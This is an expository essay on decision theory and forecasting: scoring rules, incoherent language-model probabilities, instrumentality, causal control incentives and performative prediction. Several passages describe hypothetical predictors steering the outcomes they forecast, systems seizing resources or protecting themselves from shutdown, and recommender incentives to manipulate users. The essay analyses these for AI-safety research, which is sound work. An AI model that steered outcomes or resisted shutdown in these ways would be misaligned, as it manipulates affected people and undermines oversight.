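A change of belief can stand in for a change of utility because expected loss multiplies the probability of each state by the loss in that state. If we make the losses in one state four times as large and divide the odds of that state by four, every comparison between acts comes out the same. Consider two forecasters:

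- Dina believes that the chance of rain is 20%, and counts squared errors on rainy days four times as heavily as errors on dry days.
- Eli believes that the chance of rain is 50%, and counts all squared errors equally.

Both announce 50%. Suppose the barometer then falls, which is four times as likely before rain as before a dry day. Dina now believes 50% and Eli believes 80%, but both announce 80%. Their announcements will continue to match after any further evidence, as long as they agree on how likely that evidence is in each kind of weather.

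Weather records would help to tell Dina and Eli apart, but only with an assumption about how accurate their beliefs are. If it rains on 20% of the days with a 50% forecast, the forecaster could be Dina, with accurate beliefs and a lopsided utility, or Eli, with wrong beliefs and an even-handed utility. Levine makes the general point that behaviour can't identify both a system's goal and its model of the world without further assumptions.

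The inference is much easier when the observer already knows the utility function. If the forecaster's score is strictly proper, her announcements are her beliefs. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that extends this idea to other decisions. It covers agents whose choices don't change the parts of the world that determine their score, and who make nearly the best choice under many changes to their surroundings. An observer who knows such an agent's utility function can almost always work out an approximate causal model of the relevant surroundings from its behaviour.

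### A forecaster whose probabilities do not add up

Wald's theorem doesn't cover a set of forecasts that another set beats in every possible outcome. Predd and colleagues prove that if a set of forecasts is incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution contains them all, some coherent set has a lower total error in every outcome. This holds for every continuous, strictly proper rule that adds up the errors on separate events. Under these rules, no other set of forecasts does at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) examines when incoherent forecasts are beaten in this way under rules that don't just add up the errors.

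Real forecasters can fail this test. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 language models for probabilities about a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. A bettor who could use these probabilities as prices would be certain to profit by 0.011 per unit staked, by betting on the two narrow ranges and against the wide one. Nobody could place these bets, and Andrews and Sarkar use the profit only to measure incoherence.

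The same flaw costs the model accuracy. Raising the two smaller probabilities by 0.0111 each and lowering the largest by the same amount gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which fit together apart from rounding. The total squared error then falls in every case:

| Actual return | Error of stated probabilities | Error of corrected probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.5405 | 0.5401 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.5739 | 0.5735 |
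| Outside both ranges | 0.9739 | 0.9735 |

The improvement is tiny but certain. Neither switching from squared to logarithmic error nor attributing a different belief to the model would make the stated probabilities optimal.

Minus the squared error still works as a utility function for each of the three answers taken alone, because each probability is the best announcement for a forecaster who believes it. The description fails because an expected-utility maximiser has to calculate all its expectations from a single set of beliefs, and no probability distribution contains all three numbers.

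The way the researchers asked the questions supports this diagnosis. They normally put each question to the model in a separate session, so it could not see its other answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the open-weight OpenAI model they studied most closely, the average guaranteed profit was 0.0021 per unit staked, of which rounding could account for at most 0.00005. When they asked all 14 questions about a stock in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared. Random variation was not the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were the same in all five repetitions. The answers also became less coherent when the person asking mentioned something irrelevant, such as having had coffee that morning or a phone battery at 70%.

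These failures concern the probabilities that the models write down. Training scores a language model's probabilities for the next token, which always add up to one because of how the network calculates them. The figure "0.4000" is text that the model generates using those probabilities. A model can therefore have coherent probabilities for the next token and still write incoherent ones about the stock market.

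A forecaster can be perfectly coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow. Across the 15 models, the more coherent ones were usually more accurate, but the guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100 while average squared error ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

Making a forecaster more coherent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a system that asked a language model logically related questions and adjusted its answers to fit together. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent in the ways the system targeted, but not in other ways, and they were no more accurate.

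## Having a goal without planning for it

A forecaster who can't affect the weather can't plan for accuracy, so her forecasts don't reveal whether she would plan if she could. Suppose she has a lever that starts a cloud-seeding machine. Pulling it raises tomorrow's chance of rain from 50% to 95%, which makes tomorrow much easier to forecast. But pulling it also leaves her less time to read today's instruments, so she announces a 60% chance of rain today instead of the correct 70% that a careful reading would have given her.

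| | Expected squared error today | Expected squared error tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the lever | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Pulls the lever | 0.22 | 0.0475 | 0.2675 |

Pulling the lever makes today's answer worse but lowers the total error. A forecaster who wants the lowest total error therefore pulls it, while one who only tries to give the best answer to each day's question leaves it alone. Both have accuracy as their goal, but only the first plans ahead to achieve it.

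### Two ways to minimise error

Let $h_t$ be everything the forecaster has seen by day $t$, $Y_t$ that day's weather, and $s$ her error. A forecaster who doesn't plan chooses each forecast by

$$x_t=\arg\min_x\;\mathbb{E}\left[s(Y_t,x)\mid h_t\right]$$

and takes no other steps to improve her score. A planner chooses a whole policy $\pi$, which covers levers as well as forecasts, to minimise $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t s(Y_t,x_t)\right]$. If nothing she does affects the weather or what she learns about it, both methods lead to the same forecasts.

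A utility function does fit the forecaster who leaves the lever, but it isn't minus her total error. When the chance of rain is $p$ and she announces $x$, her expected squared error is $p(1-p)+(x-p)^2$, and only the second term depends on her forecast. Pulling the lever cuts tomorrow's $p(1-p)$ from 0.25 to 0.0475. If her utility is $-(x-p)^2$, that reduction adds nothing to it. Leaving the lever gives her 0 over the two days and pulling it gives her −0.01, so she leaves it.

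This function compares each forecast only with others she could have made from the same information. Maximising it leads her to make the same forecasts as maximising negative squared error, and the two lead to different choices only when she can change the day's conditions.

For the new function to remove her reason to pull the lever, she must find the best forecast whenever she tries. If she often miscalculates, and makes smaller mistakes when the weather is easy to forecast, she could still gain by pulling it.

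### Instrumentality

Porby, a pseudonymous author who writes about AI safety on online forums, calls this dimension instrumentality, meaning the degree to which a system takes steps that it doesn't value in themselves in order to reach a goal. A program that learns a game with thousands of moves before any reward must learn a policy made up almost entirely of such steps. A predictor that is graded immediately on each output doesn't need any, because nothing comes between its action and its goal. Porby therefore treats the action and the goal as the same thing.

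Many cases lie in between. Suppose a critic grades a language model on a long passage, and the grade influences which opening words the model chooses. Those words are then partly a means of reaching later words that the critic will grade highly. Or suppose a system has to cross a landscape, collect clues and trick gatekeepers before it can deliver its forecast. Its final output is still a prediction, but most of its actions are preparation for making it.

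A system with low instrumentality can still reason about the future. To predict the next word of a detective story, a model may have to infer who the murderer is, but it doesn't choose the word to bring about that ending.

The steps in calculating a single forecast also matter only for their result. porby accepts that these steps are instrumental in a sense, and sees no deep difference in kind between them and steps in the outside world. The important differences are in what the steps do and how far their effects extend.

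### Goal-agnostic systems

In *FAQ*, porby calls a system "goal agnostic" if it meets two conditions. First, it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, and is best described as a consistent expected-utility maximiser whose utility function has positive terms only for "the conditional mapping of input to output". Second, a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser with preferences about the world that people could not correct.

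The forecaster with utility $-(x-p)^2$ meets the condition about preferences. When the barometer is low, she prefers a forecast of 70% to one of 60%, but she doesn't care whether the barometer is low or whether it rains.

To explain why the other condition is needed, porby imagines two programs in a box with a switch. One does nothing, and the other tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can. The box has no unconditional preferences, because what it pursues depends on the switch, but it is still dangerous. porby compares a large language model to a switch with $10^{500}$ positions, only one of which selects the harmful program. He expects broad predictors to meet both conditions, because the many people and programs they learn to predict share no preferences about the world.

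The definition depends on what "best described" means. As the trivial construction showed, some utility function fits any behaviour, and a forecaster's announcement is itself an event in the world, so any system can be described as having preferences about the world. If the definition ruled out every such description, it would exclude every system. porby explains that the function over inputs and outputs should be one of the simplest descriptions of the system. Applying the definition therefore requires a judgement about simplicity, as many tests of goal-directedness do.

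One reader objected to the word "utility" because decision theorists assign utilities to outcomes or states of the world, not to plans or pieces of text. porby replied that a system is part of the world, so its own behaviour can be one of the outcomes it has preferences about. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports this reply, since it allows any finite set of outcomes. But the word is still misleading because it suggests planning. We expect a walker who assigns a high utility to staying dry to buy an umbrella, whereas a forecaster who assigns a high utility to announcing 70% when the barometer is low can simply announce it.

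Another reader asked how to distinguish a goal-agnostic system from one that wants to be goal agnostic. porby suggested looking for instrumental behaviour. A system that wants to perform Bayesian inference might seize resources to do more of it, while one that merely performs it would not. If the two behaved identically in all circumstances, porby would call both goal agnostic, and he conceded that this made the distinction almost a tautology.

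Others pointed out that a system without goals can still do harm. A good enough predictor could imitate a committee of ten clever people talking at a thousand times normal speed, and the imitated committee could make plans. A powerful system that has no preferences about the world might also fail to check its actions for irreversible side effects. porby agreed with both points. The people who use a predictor may also make plans, even if the predictor itself doesn't.

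### Control incentives in a diagram

Causal influence diagrams offer a more formal way to ask whether a system would gain by influencing something. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them to analyse systems trained to optimise an objective. Each diagram has a decision, one or more utilities, and other variables, and its arrows show direct causal influence. An arrow into the decision shows what the system observes before choosing. For the forecaster without a lever, the diagram is:

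```
air pressure → weather  → score
air pressure → forecast → score
```

A weather forecaster's decision is her forecast, and her utility is the score it receives. She would benefit from controlling the weather, because she could make it rain, forecast a 100% chance of rain and have no error. Decision theorists say that the weather has a positive value of control. But in a causal diagram of the problem, no arrow leads from her forecast to the weather, so she can't control the weather through her forecast.

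An instrumental control incentive requires both that control would be useful and that the decision provides it. The definition compares the system's expected utility with what it would get if one variable, $X$, responded to a different decision, $d$. There is an incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[U_{X_d}\mid o\right]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[U\mid o\right],$$

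where $o$ is what the system observes. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility when $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$, while the system still makes the decision that $\pi^*$ recommends. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility.

The lever adds a path of this kind:

```
lever → tomorrow's weather → tomorrow's score
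```

To minimise her total error, the forecaster should pull the lever and announce 95% tomorrow, for an expected error of 0.0475 that day. If she did both but tomorrow's weather were what it would have been without the pull, her expected error would rise to 0.4525. The difference shows she has an instrumental control incentive on tomorrow's weather. If only today's score counts as utility, the incentive disappears.

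So we can't tell from the diagram whether she plans until we know which scores she cares about. The diagram also describes optimal policies, not her actual reasons. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes these incentives from intentions, which concern why an agent chose its policy. A forecaster could have an incentive to pull the lever without ever thinking of doing so.

A diagram may also omit something the system can affect. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the example of a Super Mario game that runs arbitrary code if the player makes the right sequence of moves. Someone who modelled only the intended game would miss this.

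A content recommendation program that chooses posts to maximise clicks has an incentive to influence its users' opinions, since a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the program on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions doesn't raise the score.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out a problem with this solution. If designers build the user model from records of how people responded to past recommendations, its predictions may already include the effects of changed opinions. The program would then adapt to how posts change people, although the original diagram shows no incentive to influence them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such diagrams are reliable only when changing how one part of the world works does not change how any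 other part works, apart from the system's decisions.

### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues propose testing for agency by asking whether a system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit passes, because it would charge different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

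Their example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts choosing left is responding to the effects of its choices.

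The test can also separate ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a way of getting the cheese.

The same method works for the lever. If the forecaster pulls it every evening, she may be planning or she may have a habit. If we tell her that the lever now makes the weather harder to predict, a planner will stop pulling it, but someone with a habit will carry on. If we stop scoring tomorrow's forecast, a planner loses her reason to pull the lever, which shows that she valued predictable weather only for her score.

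The answer depends on which variables the observer includes in the model. If the observer leaves out the score, the test identifies the things that directly affect the score as goals. The planner would then appear to value the weather for its own sake.

The result also depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. A trained network with fixed weights usually fails the test, because it can't adapt if its outputs start to have different effects. The network together with its training process can pass, because retraining would change the network's behaviour. Whether training for accuracy can produce a network that does its own planning is a separate question.

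A predictor that doesn't plan can also be part of a system that does. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system with a critic and an actor. The critic forecasts the reward of each action, and its utility is minus the squared error. The actor uses these forecasts to choose actions. A modeller who treats the actor as a mechanism rather than an agent would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. But the two parts together steer towards high reward, and a diagram that treats them as one agent shows this incentive.

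### A thermostat and a chess program

A thermostat seems to have a simple goal, such as keeping a room at 20°C. In Levine's example, someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder still. By the test of Kenton and colleagues, the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its designers, because they would have built it differently for an air conditioner.

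An influence diagram, however, shows an instrumental control incentive on the temperature, because the thermostat's switch affects the temperature, which affects how close the room is to the setting. An optimal controller would respond to that incentive by reversing the switch after the rewiring, but the thermostat doesn't. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness could even give the rewired thermostat as high a score as the original, because it treats reliably missing a goal like reliably reaching it.

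In porby's terms, a thermostat is goal agnostic in an uninteresting way if its setting counts as an input, but a thermostat fixed at one temperature is not goal agnostic. While the fixed thermostat controls a heater, a utility function over temperatures predicts its behaviour well. The function stops predicting its behaviour after the rewiring because the thermostat has no model of what its switch does.

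A chess program does have such a model, but only of the board. It may sacrifice its queen because it calculates that this leads to checkmate six moves later, which is a plan in the ordinary sense. If someone gives it a new rule for how pawns move, it will recalculate and play differently.

Suppose, however, that its opponent gets tired in long games. The program's moves can now affect the result by tiring the opponent, so a player who cared only about winning would have an incentive to prolong the game. An ordinary chess program would play exactly as before, since its calculations include only board positions. It passes the test for agency with respect to the board but not with respect to the opponent's tiredness.

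porby contrasts two other systems that could beat a human at chess. One is a text predictor that receives the record of a game between strong players and produces the moves likely to come next. The other has unlimited computing power and searches every possible action for whatever minimises its chance of losing. Both might win every game, but the one that searches every action could have drastic effects outside the game. The predictor's moves fit a preference for winning, but that preference belongs to the player it imitates. With a different input, it would imitate someone else.

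A weather forecaster can be like the ordinary chess program. She might simulate thousands of possible storms many days ahead without ever considering changing the weather. She can plan within a calculation without having plans for the world, as long as the calculation doesn't include her own actions as ways to change it.

### What the utility function predicts

The utility function $-(x-p)^2$ lets us make informative predictions about a forecaster who doesn't plan. If she moves to a new city and gets new instruments, we should expect her to announce the best probability they support. We should also expect her to refuse to make today's forecast worse in order to make tomorrow's better, which is why she leaves the lever alone.

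A utility function equal to minus the squared error predicts the same forecasts, but it implies preferences the forecaster may not have. Her expected squared error is 0.0099 in a desert with a 1% chance of rain and 0.25 in a city with a 50% chance. If this function described all her preferences, she would rather work in the desert and would give something up to move there. But her forecasts can't show whether she prefers easy questions, just as they can't show which weather she prefers.

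Her goal of accuracy gives a forecaster who doesn't plan no reason to look for ways to get more utility, although the word "utility" also suggests that she will. Writers on AI safety expect capable systems with goals in the world to acquire resources and protect themselves, because both help with almost any goal. Computers, better instruments and protection from being switched off might all improve her future forecasts, but she takes no steps towards future forecasts.

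She isn't cautious either. If pulling the lever didn't affect today's forecast, she would be indifferent between pulling it and leaving it. And if someone wired the cloud-seeding machine to start whenever she announced 70% or more, she would still announce 70% when that was the right answer, even if the machine would flood the town the next day.

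## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasts about people often change what people do. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. A navigation service that predicts a clear road sends drivers onto it, and the road fills up. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named this phenomenon and gave it a mathematical theory.

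For a forecaster with this kind of influence, "minimise prediction error" could mean finding a forecast that will be exactly right after people have reacted to it, or finding the forecast with the lowest expected error after they have reacted. These would be the same forecast if she had no influence, but they usually differ when she does.

### The accurate forecast and the best-scoring one

In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that a forecast can change the outcome and still be right, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*. The argument can be shown on a square graph, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome it causes on the vertical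 axis, both running from 0 to 1. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. A forecast at that point is called a fixed point, and it is exactly right once its own effect on the outcome is counted.

Suppose a forecaster announces the chance that a town's petrol stations will run dry this weekend. The higher her figure, the more drivers rush to fill their tanks. If she announces $x$, the true chance becomes $f(x)=0.2+0.5x$. The fixed point is 40%, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Her expected squared error is

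$$f(x)(1-x)^2+(1-f(x))x^2 \;=\; f(x)-2x f(x)+x^2 \;=\; 0.20+0.1x.$$

The error is lowest when $x$ is 0, so the best-scoring forecast is that there is no chance of a shortage, even though the true chance is then 20%. Perdomo and colleagues call this forecast the performative optimum.

As with the weather forecaster, her expected error is the uncertainty, here $f(x)(1-f(x))$, plus the squared gap between her figure and the true chance.

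| Announced chance | True chance | Error from uncertainty | Error from the gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

A forecast of 0% is wrong by 20 percentage points, but announcing it calms drivers and makes the weekend easier to predict. The gain in predictability outweighs the penalty for being wrong.

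### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of reducing error. Let $E(x,q)$ be the expected error of announcing $x$ when the true chance is $q$, and suppose the forecaster currently announces $c$. If she switches to $x$, her new error is

$$E(x,f(x)) \;=\; E(x,f(c)) \;+\; \bigl[E(x,f(x))-E(x,f(c))\bigr].$$

The first term is the error the new forecast would have if people kept behaving as they do now, and lowering it is learning. The bracket is the change in error caused by the change in people's behaviour, and lowering that is steering.

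If she moves her forecast from 40% to 0%, her error under current behaviour rises from 0.24 to 0.40, because petrol runs out on 40% of weekends and she would be saying that it never does. The drivers' reaction then lowers the error to 0.20. She ends up with a lower error than before, even though she has learned nothing about petrol and her new forecast fits the existing data much worse.

The two kinds of forecast also need different evidence. To check for a fixed point, a forecaster can publish a figure, record how often the event happens, and see whether the two match. To check that a forecast is the best-scoring one, she has to know what would have happened under every other forecast. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason the best-scoring forecast is usually much harder to find. It also stresses that neither property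 implies the other.

### Why the two rarely coincide

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that no strictly proper scoring rule always gives a fixed point the best expected score. Its first proposition shows that, for any such rule and any fixed point that gives every outcome a probability above zero, people could react in a way that makes this the only fixed point and yet gives some other forecast a better expected score. This can happen even when the reaction is damped, meaning a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the true chance.

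The proof starts from an imagined case in which the true chance of an event always equals the announced forecast. Under squared error, announcing 40% then has an expected error of 0.24, and announcing 10% has one of 0.09. If the forecast's influence is slightly weaker, so that announcing $x$ makes the true chance $0.04+0.9x$, 40% is the only fixed point, meaning the only forecast that equals the chance it produces. Announcing 10% makes the true chance 13%, so the forecast is inaccurate, but its expected error is 0.114, less than half that of announcing 40%.

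Their second theorem shows that such cases are typical. The reason is visible in the slope of the expected squared error, which is

$$\underbrace{2\,(x-f(x))}_{\text{learning}}\;+\;\underbrace{f'(x)\,(1-2x)}_{\text{steering}}.$$

*State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) contains the general version of this formula, with a learning term that holds the data fixed and a steering term that tracks the forecast's influence on the data. The slope must be zero at the best-scoring forecast, unless that forecast is 0% or 100%. The learning term is already zero at a fixed point, so for a fixed point between those extremes to score best, the steering term must also be zero. That requires either a forecast of exactly 50% or a reaction that is flat at that forecast.

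Oesterheld and colleagues make "typical" precise by drawing the reaction $f$ at random from a family of twice continuously differentiable curves. They assume that the scoring rule is strictly proper and twice differentiable, and that the curve's height and slope at each point have a joint probability density that never exceeds some fixed limit. The density condition means that no exact combination of height and slope has positive probability. Then, with probability one, no forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is both a fixed point and optimal. The theorem doesn't cover the petrol forecaster's best announcement, 0%, but that isn't a fixed point either.

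Perdomo and colleagues' paper describes a coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. With one choice of their numbers, announcing a probability $x$ of heads makes the true chance $0.5+0.2x$. The fixed point, where the forecast equals the chance it produces, is 62.5%. The best-scoring forecast is 66.7%, which makes the true chance 63.3%. The forecaster exaggerates because this makes the coin a little more predictable, though it only lowers the expected squared error from 0.2344 to 0.2333.

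The two forecasts almost never match, but the gap between them can be small. The theorem treats a total lack of influence as infinitely rare, and even a negligible influence is enough to separate them. For two outcomes and squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true chance is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. For the coin, this limit is 0.2 × 16.7, or 3.3 percentage points, which is exactly the gap. In their simulations of 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each, the straight-line distance between the optimal forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, which is large enough to mislead someone relying on the forecast.

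With two possible outcomes, a scoring rule designed for the purpose can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as we like, but it makes the stakes very uneven. An expert might have to be paid millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can bring the forecast this close to the truth for all reactions of a given strength to the forecast.

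### Which forecaster maximises expected utility

The petrol forecaster who announces 0% fits the standard model. Each announcement is a lottery with its own chance of a shortage. She picks the one with the lowest expected squared error, so she maximises expected utility if her utility is minus the squared error.

Under the same utility function, a forecaster who announces 40% gets 0.04 less utility than she could. Her choice maximises expected utility only relative to the belief that the chance is 40% whatever she announces. That belief is false, but she can't discover this from her records, because petrol does run out on 40% of the weekends for which she forecasts 40%. For this reason, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers.

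Oesterheld and colleagues model this forecaster as two players in a game. One chooses a forecast to match the current belief, and the other chooses a belief to match the true chance given the forecast. Neither anticipates the other's response, and they settle only at a fixed point. The researchers connect this model to causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it causes. But a causal decision theorist who knew that her announcement causes panic buying among drivers would announce 0%. She would announce 40% only if she left that causal link out of her reasoning.

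Another utility function seems to avoid the false belief. The forecaster who left the weather lever alone had a utility of minus the squared gap between her forecast and the true chance. Here that utility is $-(x-f(x))^2$, which is zero at 40% and negative everywhere else. A forecaster can maximise it while knowing how drivers react.

This function, however, needs a more detailed description of outcomes. Suppose she has announced 40% and compares three situations: a true chance of 30%, a true chance of 50%, and a coin toss to decide between those two. The first two each score −0.01, while the coin toss scores 0 because it makes the overall chance 40%. If an outcome consists only of the forecast and whether petrol ran out, she prefers the coin toss to either of the chances it mixes, which violates the independence axiom. Her preferences become consistent if the outcome also includes the true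 chance, because a coin toss between 30% and 50% is then different from a true chance of 40%.

### Partial agency

*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) describes systems that optimise through some of their channels of influence and ignore others. A forecast affects its own error directly, by being close to or far from the outcome, and indirectly, by changing the outcome. The forecaster who announces 40% optimises only through the direct channel. Demski finds the same one-way pattern in ordinary belief, where we are supposed to fix a mismatch between beliefs and reality by changing the beliefs.

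Myopia, a kind of partial agency, means caring only about the current question, as the weather forecaster did when she left the lever alone. Myopia alone doesn't make her announce fixed points. If she takes over the petrol forecast and considers only this weekend's score, her best announcement is still 0%, because a single forecast can influence the outcome it is scored on. In the comments on his essay, Demski accepted that myopia is probably the weaker condition.

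Demski argues that ordinary training on examples tends to produce this restraint. Suppose a network could answer one question slightly worse in a way that made the next question much easier. Training penalises whatever produced the worse answer and rewards whatever answered the easy question well, which may be a different part of the network. In that case, the manipulating part loses influence. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story Demski published in October 2019, is about a fictional prediction machine and the danger of self-fulfilling forecasts. Commentators disagreed with him on the separate question of whether real training leaves systems that steer.

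### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

Engineers usually train a predictor by collecting outcomes, treating them as fixed, and adjusting the predictor to fit them. This keeps the learning term in the error's gradient and drops the steering term, which accounts for the forecast's effect on the data. Programmers call this omission a stop-gradient.

Suppose the petrol forecaster starts at 0% and sets each new forecast equal to the frequency of shortages that the last one produced. She announces 20%, then 30%, then 35%, and approaches 40%. Each new forecast fits the latest data as well as possible, but her expected error once people react to it rises from 0.20 to 0.22, 0.23 and 0.235. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such retraining settles at a stable point when the forecast's influence is weak enough relative to the shape of the error function. For squared error and a single probability,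 a reaction slope below 1 is enough. The slope here is 0.5, so the distance to 40% halves each time.

This training minimises $\tfrac12(x-0.4)^2$ rather than the actual error, because the learning term, $2(x-f(x))=x-0.4$, is the slope of that function. With one question, such a function always exists as long as the learning term is continuous, but with two questions it may not.

Imagine a service that forecasts whether each of two cafés, North and South, will be full. Locals avoid crowds, so a high forecast for South sends them to North. Tourists seek crowds, so a high forecast for North draws them away from South. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the forecasts for North and South, and let $a$, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the reaction. The true chances are

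$$f_1=0.5+a(x_2-0.5),\qquad f_2=0.5-a(x_1-0.5).$$

Training that ignores influence moves each forecast against its own learning term:

$$g_1=2(x_1-0.5)-2a(x_2-0.5),\qquad g_2=2(x_2-0.5)+2a(x_1-0.5).$$

If $g_1$ and $g_2$ were the two slopes of a single smooth function, $g_1$ would change with $x_2$ at the same rate as $g_2$ changes with $x_1$, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The rates are $-2a$ and $+2a$, which are equal only when $a$ is zero. So if there is any influence, the training isn't gradient descent on any such function.

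Some functions may still decrease during training. The total expected error for the two cafés is $0.5+(x_1-0.5)^2+(x_2-0.5)^2$, and small training steps reduce it. The forecasts spiral in towards 50% for both cafés instead of following the path of steepest descent.

Larger steps can remove even this. Let $a$ be 1, and suppose the service replaces both forecasts each week with the true chances that the last pair produced:

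| Week | Forecast for North | Forecast for South |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 70% |
| 5 | 70% | 50% |

No function of the forecasts can fall every week, because the forecasts are back where they started by week 5, and the function would have to be lower than its own starting value. Similarly, no utility function could rise with every trade the professor made, because he traded through three contracts and ended up with the one he started with.

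*Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024) allows for this effect by measuring training progress by the expected error on whatever data the current model produces. This function changes at every step, so the training always has an objective, though not a fixed one.

A utility function can still fit the final forecasts. The cross-derivatives describe the path of training, while a utility function for the finished predictor only has to rank its forecasts above the alternatives. With small steps, training ends at 50% for both cafés, where both forecasts are right. The negative of the sum of the squared gaps is highest there, and in this example so is the negative of the total error. Even the service whose forecasts cycle makes the best forecasts each week, on the assumption that last week's chances still hold.

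### Several fixed points

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely, so the true chance depends on the forecast. If the newspaper announces a probability of $x$, the true chance is $x-1.5(x-0.1)(x-0.6)(x-0.9)$. A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would therefore be exactly right. Accuracy doesn't determine which of the three to announce, though the choice would matter a great deal to the bank's customers.

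A forecaster who wants the lowest squared error but considers only fixed points would be indifferent between 10% and 90%, which both have an expected error of 0.09, and would reject 60%, which has 0.24. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point that lies between others is never the best of them. Without the restriction, she would announce 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely and gives the lowest possible expected error, 0.054.

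Retraining instead selects a fixed point according to the starting forecast. If the newspaper starts below 60% and keeps updating its forecast to match what happens, it ends at 10%. If it starts above 60%, it ends at 90%. The bank probably survives in only one of these cases, but nothing in the procedure compares them.

Participants in an early online discussion of question-answering AI disagreed about whether selecting a self-consistent answer amounts to having a utility function. One described a system that checks each possible answer and discards any that would become false once announced. Another replied that this process ranks some futures above others. This participant argued that if announcing X would prevent X, while announcing Y would bring Y about, the system reports Y and so has a utility function that ranks Y above X. The first participant objected that a utility function must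 rank futures by more than their probability, and that a designer can remove any such additional criterion and leave only the probabilities.

The reply is right that the filter ranks answers. Its ranking can be expressed as minus the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, and for the bank, 10%, 60% and 90% tie for the top. But this is a preference for forecasts that match the true chance, and it gives the system no reason to want a run or to want the bank to survive. The system will report 10% if it checks answers from 0% upwards, and 90% if it checks from 100% downwards. Saying that the first version likes solvent banks and the second likes runs would only restate the order in which each one searches.

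The objection is incomplete too, because the likelihood of a run depends on the system's answer. "Report what is likely" therefore doesn't determine an answer unless something else selects one, which could be a score, a starting point or an order of search. Only a score gives the system a reason to favour one future over another.

### No fixed point at all

When the reaction jumps, the line on the graph can go from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Neither figure is accurate as a forecast, because 90% triggers the care and 20% doesn't. Repeated retraining moves the forecast back and forth across the threshold. The best-scoring forecast is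 exactly 70%, because it is the highest figure that doesn't trigger the care. Its expected squared error is 0.13, but the patients don't get the extra care, so their chance of dying stays at 90%.

A forecaster can restore a kind of accuracy by randomising. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters can always efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even when a small change in the forecast makes outcomes jump. In the hospital example, the forecaster could announce 70% for five patients in seven and slightly above 70% for the other two. Then 90% of the first group and 20% of the second would die, which averages 70%. The forecasts would look perfectly calibrated to anyone who rounded them to 70%.

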